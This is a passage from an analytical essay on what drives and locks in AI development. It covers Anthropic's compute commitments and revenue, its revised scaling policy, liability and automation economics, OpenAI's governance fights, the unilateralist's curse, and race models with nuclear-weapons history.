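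If Anthropic stopped growing and stayed at the third quarter's pace, it would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised about $105 billion more by selling shares in November, which brings the total to roughly $525 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the commitments due before the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. Partner fees and marketing, at their recent share of revenue, would take another $55 billion. The remaining $20 billion or so probably couldn't cover salaries and everything else for more than four years. The commitments figure also excludes at least $125 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic could drop some of the conditional deals, but on these figures it needs to keep growing, though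 far more slowly than it has been.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise and, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, can leave at any time. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible, so that it can still pay for its compute if demand is lower than expected.

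Some of the financing makes slowing down more expensive. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of rent on chips by giving their maker, Broadcom, notes that convert into shares. The notes carry 9% interest, but UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that the rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add about $1.7 billion in interest in the first year. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) reports that Google can likewise tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

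But Anthropic can use the computing it has bought for things other than training more powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic told investors demand exceeded its capacity. A pause in training would therefore free machines to serve paying customers. The contracts commit Anthropic to a certain scale of business, but they commit it to the race for capability only if customers would leave a company that stopped improving its models.

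### Revenue still to come

Whether customers would leave depends on how much more they will pay for a better model. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, model a developer choosing how capable to make its AI. Their subject is electricity and climate, but the condition they derive is useful more widely. If the market value of capability grows at least as fast as the energy needed to produce it, the developer pushes to the frontier. Otherwise, energy costs limit how far it goes. For example, if a better model needs four times the energy, the developer will continue if customers will pay five times as much, but will eventually stop short of the frontier if they will pay only three times as much.

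Anthropic has recently been in the first position. Its revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and $5 billion of expensive short-term computing helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but it shows that the condition can fail.

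The fear of losing revenue also affects the most consequential choice these companies face. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the core business plan in the company's prospectus is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. If he is right, expected revenue is pushing Anthropic towards the feedback loop in AI research that could make an early lead hardest to reverse.

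*What They Don't Teach You about Artificial Intelligence at Business School* (Naudé, 2024) makes the much broader claim that capitalist firms must grow or collapse. This fits a laboratory with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments better than it fits Microsoft, which could stop buying chips and remain very profitable. Naudé also thought that AI was meeting diminishing returns, which has proved a poor forecast of demand.

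### A pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company wants in place as its models become more powerful. From 2023 it included a promise to pause development if the safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now publishes plans for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models instead.

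The main reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argued that a single company may be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the best-funded state hackers.

Critics reply that the promise now no longer applies exactly when keeping it would be expensive. A company far ahead of its rivals would lose little by pausing, but the lead has changed hands so often since 2024 that this condition for pausing would seldom have held. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the October prospectus, where he thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks it will not slow down on its own.

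It is less clear that profit caused the change. A charity that wanted to stay at the frontier for its safety research could have made the same argument about rivals. The agreement on Broadcom's notes came a month later, so its penalties can't have forced the decision, although managers may have expected to need such deals. Still, staying at the frontier is extremely expensive, and the company gets the money from customers and investors who want the best model. The competitive and commercial explanations are hard to separate, so outsiders should be wary of accepting either as complete.

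Caution continued under the new policy, but it is no longer required. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes a delay in training a powerful model because of security concerns. Other laboratories also paused some work during 2026. *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) reports that when the shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required and said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". His statement includes no way to tell whether he has broken it.

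Outside shareholders can't easily make him break it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But none of this releases Anthropic from its contracts. The November sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares opened at $111.50 against an offer price of $83, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The cash makes a pause easier to afford, but the share price reflects expectations of a great deal of growth, and a fall would make it more expensive to raise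 money or pay employees in shares.

### When caution pays

Profit can also favour restraint. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does has a reason to prevent it, an insurer can charge careless companies more, and customers may avoid a product they don't trust.

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A ruling for the coalition could make caution much more attractive, but the allegation is novel and so far unproven.

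Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $10 billion a year. A company worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt before paying in full, so its expected loss is only $1 billion a year. The company will take too little care even if the courts work perfectly and its managers think only of the long-term value of its shares.

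Insurers could help by requiring safety measures before they offer cover, but they can also refuse to offer it. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude claims involving AI. Nuclear power is a discouraging precedent. In the 1950s private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million. Their reluctance was a warning about the risk, but Congress kept it from deterring investment by passing the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability.

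Businesses that rely on AI want it to be dependable and secure, and a few large buyers could insist on high standards, since five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. But they also want capable models. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Claude models and to an impressive rival from OpenAI. Buyers notice a weaker model within days but may never be affected by a risk that falls mainly on other people.

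### The kind of AI that profit favours

Profit may influence what companies build as well as how fast they build it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019) that private returns steer too much innovation towards replacing workers and too little towards giving them new and more valuable work. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the wages it saves, while the worker and the local economy bear much of the loss.

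Taxes make this worse. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more and equipment and software at about 5%. If a worker will do a job for $100 and a machine can do it for $110, taxes of 25% and 5% raise the worker's cost to $125 and the machine's to $115.50. The firm buys the machine, although the worker would have done the job with fewer resources.

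Research on earlier automation provides some support. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets with more and less exposure to industrial robots. One extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

But technology also creates work. David Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. AI can help people who already have jobs too. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents for *Generative AI at Work* (2023) and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems the agents solved per hour by 14%, and by 34% among the least skilled.

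Neither finding is conclusive. Autor and colleagues also found that automation had eroded demand for labour faster since 1980 than before, while the creation of new work had not sped up to match. The customer-support assistant only suggested replies to a person, whereas laboratories now sell agents that complete whole tasks. Anthropic charges mainly by use, so it probably earns more from a customer who hands over an entire job than from one whose staff ask a few questions a day. None of these studies measures what engineers would have built under different taxes, which is the comparison needed to test Acemoglu's argument.

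If he is right, the direction may still be easier to change than the word "lock-in" suggests. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2012 that well-designed climate policy could turn research towards clean technology, and that the shift could last after the policy was relaxed because researchers build on earlier work in their field. Policy could likewise turn research towards AI that works alongside people, and the same feedback would then help to keep it there.

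### What a crash would undo

A financial crash would come close to removing the profit motive while leaving the other drivers in place. A small one came at the end of October 2026, when Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft together lost about $900 billion of market value in a day. Three weeks later, investors were paying a third more than the offer price for Anthropic's shares.

In earlier busts, companies failed but their networks survived. Britain's railways grew from about 2,000 miles of track in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, even though railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. Global Crossing, which laid undersea fibre-optic cables, went bankrupt in 2002 with $22 billion of assets on its books. A Singaporean company later bought a majority stake for $250 million and kept the cables in use. In both cases investors lost fortunes, but the public kept a network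 that was cheap to run and lasted for decades.

AI chips don't last as long as cables. Three years after a crash, a cable with a 25-year life has 22 good years left, while a chip with a five-year life has two. Newer chips may make an older one uneconomic even sooner.

Lenders are already worried about the resale value of AI chips. In a $63 billion deal, a new company is borrowing from banks and the investment firm Blackstone to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has promised to cover the difference between the chips' sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. So if $40 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warns that these specialised chips are harder to lease to another customer than Nvidia's, because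 fewer customers can use them.

A crash would therefore undo more of the AI build-out than a crash undid of the railways. Within a few years much of the computing power would be obsolete, and few companies could pay for new training runs on the present scale. The data-centre buildings, grid connections, published methods and trained models would remain, as would the engineers who know how to build more models. Military customers would still want AI, though a defence ministry would struggle to replace more than $700 billion a year of private spending. Profit seems to sustain the present scale and speed of AI development, and its hold on the path would weaken quickly if the revenue failed to appear.

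The industry that emerged might still be harder to steer. Laboratories with large debts would fail first, and companies with profitable older businesses could buy their models and hire their staff cheaply, leaving fewer firms in charge. If the financial system were in danger, a government might also rescue the companies to save the banks, and taxpayers would then have a stake in the same path. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh points out that suppliers' guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

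## Judging how far the ambition of a few people decides the path

Critics who say that ego drives AI development usually mean that a few people make the important decisions, and that these people overrate their own judgement, want to be first or to be remembered, and decide in haste. Nobody can measure ego, but evidence can support or weaken each of these claims.

### Who decides

In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk a plan for a laboratory that would create the first general AI. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and two men who had made their fortunes from eBay and Facebook. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, which compiles messages made public through Musk's later lawsuit. The founders announced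 the laboratory that December as OpenAI, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs.

Elsewhere, founders get similar power from shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each and most others carry one. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality. Meta's virtual reality division lost nearly $14 billion that year and about $16 billion the next, and the other shareholders couldn't have outvoted him even if they had all agreed. In the summer of 2023 Meta took an irreversible step by letting people download the parameters of its Llama 2 model. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the votes at Alphabet, and Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority on most matters.

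### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten developers each have a system that would do harm if launched. Each tests its system honestly and independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one misjudges its system and launches it is about 40%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem and gave it a general form in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If N agents can each take a step alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic agent therefore decides, even though the group's average opinion may be sound. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

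"Lock-in of AI development" cites Thomas Austin as one example. Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

All the agents in the model want the common good and are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Replacing ten arrogant leaders with ten modest but equally fallible ones would therefore leave the chance of a harmful launch at 40%. Arrogance adds to the danger by raising p, each developer's chance of error. If overconfidence doubled p to 10%, the chance of a harmful launch would rise to 65%. Cutting the number of developers from ten to three, with p at 5%, would lower it to 14%. Two common complaints about AI therefore conflict, because having fewer developers reduces mistaken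 launches but gives each person in charge more power.

Real developers' errors are not independent, because developers use similar tests, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) accept in a note to *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that real agents' information is likely to overlap. Suppose that half of each developer's 5% risk comes from a flaw in a test they all use, and the rest comes from their own mistakes. The chance of at least one harmful launch then falls from 40% to about 25%. If the whole risk comes from the shared flaw, the chance falls to 5%.

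That is less reassuring than it looks, because when the shared test fails, all ten developers launch together and none has a correct result with which to warn the others. The average number of harmful launches stays the same, at one for every two cases. A shared flaw also weakens the obvious remedy, a majority vote. If the ten developers' errors were independent, a majority would wrongly approve the launch about three times in a million. If half of each developer's risk is shared, a majority would do so at least 2.5% of the time.

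A developer can also allow for the curse on its own. If nine other capable teams have the same system and none has launched it, a tenth team that thinks it is safe should doubt its own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues work out how much extra confidence each agent should require. In their simple case, four agents should each act only when the estimated benefit exceeds zero by at least one standard deviation of the error. If all ten developers in the example above followed that rule, the chance of a harmful launch would fall from 40% to about 4%. A launch with a benefit as large as this one's harm would still be almost certain to happen. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* objects that rational agents wouldn't follow the naive rule anyway.

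Character still matters here, because the rule works only for leaders who treat their own unusual optimism as a warning. Leaders who take it as a sign of superior vision will do the opposite of what the rule requires.

Such leaders can find some encouragement in history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks opposed by their contemporaries have quite often brought about what people now regard as progress, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to object to their argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better. The record is also a poor guide to irreversible steps, since mavericks have mostly worked in fields where others could drop their bad ideas.

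### Whether chief executives overrate themselves

Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate measured chief executives' confidence by looking at when they cashed in their stock options. A chief executive's salary, reputation and shares all depend on one company, so a prudent executive will cash in options once they are worth a good deal. Some hold their options until the last year before expiry, apparently because they expect the shares to keep rising under their leadership. On average they don't profit from waiting, which suggests they have no special knowledge.

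In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2008), Malmendier and Tate applied this measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. The odds that a company would buy another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. A company with a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year under another chief executive would have about a 15.5% chance under an overconfident one. The buyer's shares also fell further when an overconfident chief executive announced a deal, by an average of 0.9%, against 0.12% for the others.

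Overconfidence may also have benefits. David Hirshleifer, Angie Low and Siew Hong Teoh found in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (2012) that, in innovative industries, companies with overconfident CEOs got more patents and citations for the same research spending. So AI companies may do well by choosing leaders who overrate themselves, while people outside the companies bear much of the risk. Nobody has measured the confidence of today's AI founders in this way, and the method would suit them badly because a founder may keep shares to keep control, whatever he expects the price to do.

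### The struggle for control of OpenAI

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing, and they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. Musk wanted to be chief executive and, according to a go-between, to own 50% to 60% of the shares. OpenAI's commentary quotes him writing that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". His sentence continued "but this will change quickly", and he had in mind a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

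On 20 September two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he had said he hated the role. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create an AI dictatorship, and thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could do the same. They also asked Altman why he wanted to be chief executive so much, since his stated reasons had changed, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control. By the emails' timestamps, Musk called off the discussions nine minutes after they wrote.

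These emails are strong evidence that a few people expected to control AGI and argued over which of them should, but weaker evidence of their motives. Someone who craves power and someone who sincerely trusts nobody else with it would ask for the same shares and title. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them while defending itself against Musk. Musk was quick to see ego in others, writing in December 2018 that Jeff Bezos's had blinded him to how far his rocket company had fallen behind.

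The court decided nothing about anyone's motives in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that he accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and sought up to $134 billion and their removal. After a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jurors answered only the questions about the deadline, so they did not rule on Musk's allegations or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, on OpenAI's counter-charge that he had tried to poach its staff for a rival business. Musk said he would appeal.

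This distrust has led to more laboratories, though its causes are harder to see. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they didn't want Google to reach AGI first. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left it and founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each founder could give respectable reasons, but each new laboratory increases N, the number of developers. If each developer independently has a 5% risk of a harmful launch, going from one developer to five raises the chance of at least one such launch from 5% to 23%.

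In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. This promise could help to distinguish the wish for a good outcome from the wish to be first. OpenAI has not stopped competing to assist any rival, though it can always say that none has met the conditions.

### Five days in November 2023

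On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to do so because a non-profit board controlled the company and Altman had no block of votes like Zuckerberg's. Within three days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

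In the meantime the directors had appointed Emmett Shear, a technology executive who had argued two months earlier that AI development should slow from a speed of 10 to a 1 or 2. He lasted about three days before the company's staff and main investor forced a reversal, and he had no chance to change anything. This is the closest recorded case to a test of replacing the head of a leading AI laboratory with someone who wanted to go more slowly.

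If the employees rebelled out of personal loyalty to Altman, then he mattered a great deal as an individual. But many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and they might have rebelled against anyone who put that sale at risk. The dismissal was also more than a contest between caution and ambition. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

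### A chatbot in thirteen days

The release of ChatGPT is a well-known example of a hasty decision in AI. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported that OpenAI's staff had been preparing GPT-4 for release in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, executives told them to release a chatbot quickly, using an older, less powerful model. Some executives worried that a rival would release one first, and they wanted users' feedback before releasing GPT-4. ChatGPT went online thirteen days later, on 30 November.

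Few people were involved in the decision, and they misjudged its effect. Helen Toner, one of the directors who later dismissed Altman, has said that the board learned of the release from Twitter. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Hao and Warzel, 2023) reports that employees bet on how many people would use the chatbot in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. However, developers had already had access to similar models for months, so the company had more experience of the risks than thirteen days implies.

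Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. In December 2022 its managers told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would harm Google's reputation more than a start-up's. They also declared a "code red", and by January they were planning to approve new products faster and reconsidering how much risk to accept. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement showed Bard making an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway, and in April it merged its two main AI research groups.

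Anthropic had also trained a chatbot by the summer of 2022 but held it back. It released Claude in March 2023. Three companies had comparable systems and two chose to wait, but OpenAI's release of ChatGPT led the other two to release theirs within four months. The unilateralist's curse works in the same way, although people still disagree about whether releasing ChatGPT was a mistake. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time, but its competitors would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot.

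### Would a successor have done the same?

In 2022, Google and Anthropic faced many of the same pressures as OpenAI and acted differently, so their leaders had a choice. This counts against the strongest form of the argument that structure matters more than ego, which is that a leader's successor would do the same because they would face the same investors, customers and rivals.

When any one company can start a race, the most eager leader decides when it starts, and removing that leader delays the race only until the next most eager one acts. In late 2022 that delay might have been short. A start-up called Character.AI had offered a public chatbot since September, and Meta had released a science chatbot, Galactica, two weeks before ChatGPT, though it withdrew the public version after three days. A different chief executive at OpenAI would probably have delayed the rush by months, perhaps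 a year. That would have mattered if companies or governments had used the time well, but it's hard to see how a change of leader would have prevented the rush.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth. Ordinary changes of leader are poor evidence because a recession can itself remove a leader, so they studied 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents after the Second World War. Growth shifted between the years before and after these deaths by more than chance would explain. A one-standard-deviation difference in the quality of a leader changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The effect came from autocracies, especially those without parties or legislatures to constrain the ruler, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

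In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied American companies whose chief executives left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Investment, borrowing and other policies changed no more after these departures than they usually do. They changed a great deal after boards forced a chief executive out, which suggests that boards pick a new leader when they already want a new policy. On this evidence, the structural reply is right about ordinary companies.

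A chief executive with most of the votes at an AI laboratory is in some ways more like one of Jones and Olken's autocrats than like the head of an ordinary company. Renée Adams, Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005) that share returns vary more at companies whose chief executives have more power over decisions. So a change of leader would probably matter more at Meta than at Microsoft, where the chief executive answers to a board he doesn't control. It would matter less for a decision that a rival could force, such as whether to release a chatbot, than for one a company can make alone, such as whether to publish a model's parameters. In 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for slower progress, as leaders might do if they wanted to leave a race but couldn't do so unilaterally.

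Taking votes away from founders would reduce the influence of one person's character, but it would not necessarily make anyone more careful. At Meta in 2022, outside shareholders wanted less spending than Zuckerberg did. But at OpenAI a year later, the largest investor and nearly all the staff defeated the directors who had tried to restrain the chief executive.

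## Judging how far war and military rivalry hold the path in place

Stopping AI development costs a company revenue, but a government may fear that stopping would make it lose a war. That fear can make a step irreversible even when undoing it would cost almost no money.

### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state that arms itself to feel safe makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. This can happen even if none of them wants a war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether others can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. Building a fortress, for example, alarms few people because it can't be used to invade a neighbour. But where attackers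 have the advantage and both kinds of preparation look alike, even a peaceful state has reason to arm first.

AI does badly on Jervis's second test because a model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model a national security matter because it is good at finding and patching such flaws. Officials in Beijing have no reason to assume that Americans would use it only for patching. It is less clear whether attackers have the advantage. Defenders can run the same model on their own code first, but many hospitals and power companies are slow to install repairs.

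US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips create the same problem. They are meant to protect the US lead, but they give China another reason to make the chips itself. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department issued new rules on remote access to certain chips and servers, and that two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later the two presidents met and discussed keeping AI safe.

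### A race between teams

Jervis's argument does not say how much safety rivals will give up for speed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a simple mathematical model to work this out. It rests on four assumptions:

- There are n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
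- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s finishes first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between teams. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

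The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is 2, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, half the gap between the least and most skilled teams possible.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

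s = μ/(en), or at s = 1 if that figure is above 1.

With two teams that are bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 2, the safety level s is 1 and there is no risk of disaster. With five such teams, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks with safety.

Now suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. When e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing if the leader wins. With a lead of 0.3 and the leader's safety at 0.5, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.2, which would give it nearly a 20% chance of success. It would therefore cut its safety, so the leader must cut first. The cutting stops when the leader's safety is Δ/e, here 0.3, because the runner-up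 then has nothing to gain by overtaking, and the chance of disaster at that point is 70%.

In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the larger risks. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
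| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In the model, information raises the danger because teams learn when the race is close. Two teams that know neither side's capability act on the average race, in which cutting corners is not worth the risk. If they know both, then three times in four the gap in capability is under 1, and the leader must give up some safety to stay ahead. Knowing nothing is always at least as safe as having information. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

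AI laboratories are close to the last row of the table. They publish test scores with each new model, and the lead changes hands so often that they all know the race is close. But the race model by Armstrong and colleagues covers only what teams know about capability. Knowing that a rival is taking precautions could have the opposite effect, and the researchers accept that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and therefore to reach agreement.

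The result depends most on enmity (e). If e is 0, every team takes every precaution and the risk is zero, however many teams there are. No team in the model makes an honest mistake, whereas honest mistakes cause all the harm in the unilateralist's curse. Other assumptions matter nearly as much. The race has one finish and one prize, safety always slows a team down, and the teams cannot make agreements. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every competitor equally. A leader who expected the damage to fall mainly on the other side would take more risk.

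Nobody has measured μ for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. For two enemies who know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67% if μ is 1, 42% if it is 2, and 23% if it is 4.

### Two decisions about nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began out of fear of a rival. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a bomb. Germany did begin research, but in 1942 its leaders decided against a full-scale effort. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory the following month, and he seems to have been the only scientist to leave the project because the Germans were not close to a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that its staff never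 worked harder than in the period after Germany surrendered.

Germany had no atomic bomb, but the United States was still fighting Japan, and many scientists thought a bomb would save lives. The project had also cost nearly $2 billion. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the war economy, warned Roosevelt to expect relentless investigation if it failed. Secrecy kept most of the project's more than 100,000 workers from knowing what they were making, so few could object. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying was scientific curiosity, and that some feared for their careers. He also recalled General Leslie Groves, the project's director, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. If he remembered correctly, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival while Germany was still one.

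The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American physicists and officials then pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. That October, all eight members present at a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build one. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and noted that America's atomic bombs were already enough for retaliation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the country could not tolerate being without the weapon if the Soviet Union had it. On 31 January 1950 President Truman met his three chief advisers on the question for about seven minutes. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could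 build it and, when told they could, said the United States had no choice.

A military programme can be hard to stop even before it has properly begun. When Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, he feared a rival he could not observe, and after the Soviet atomic test he also faced strong pressure from Congress. Money already spent cannot explain his decision, because there were no hydrogen-bomb factories to keep busy and the design then in favour turned out not to work.

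The Soviet Union might have built a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited anyway, because its atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. Both could be right, because Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the weapon, while York was asking how much harm the United States would have suffered by coming second.

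### The policy of winning

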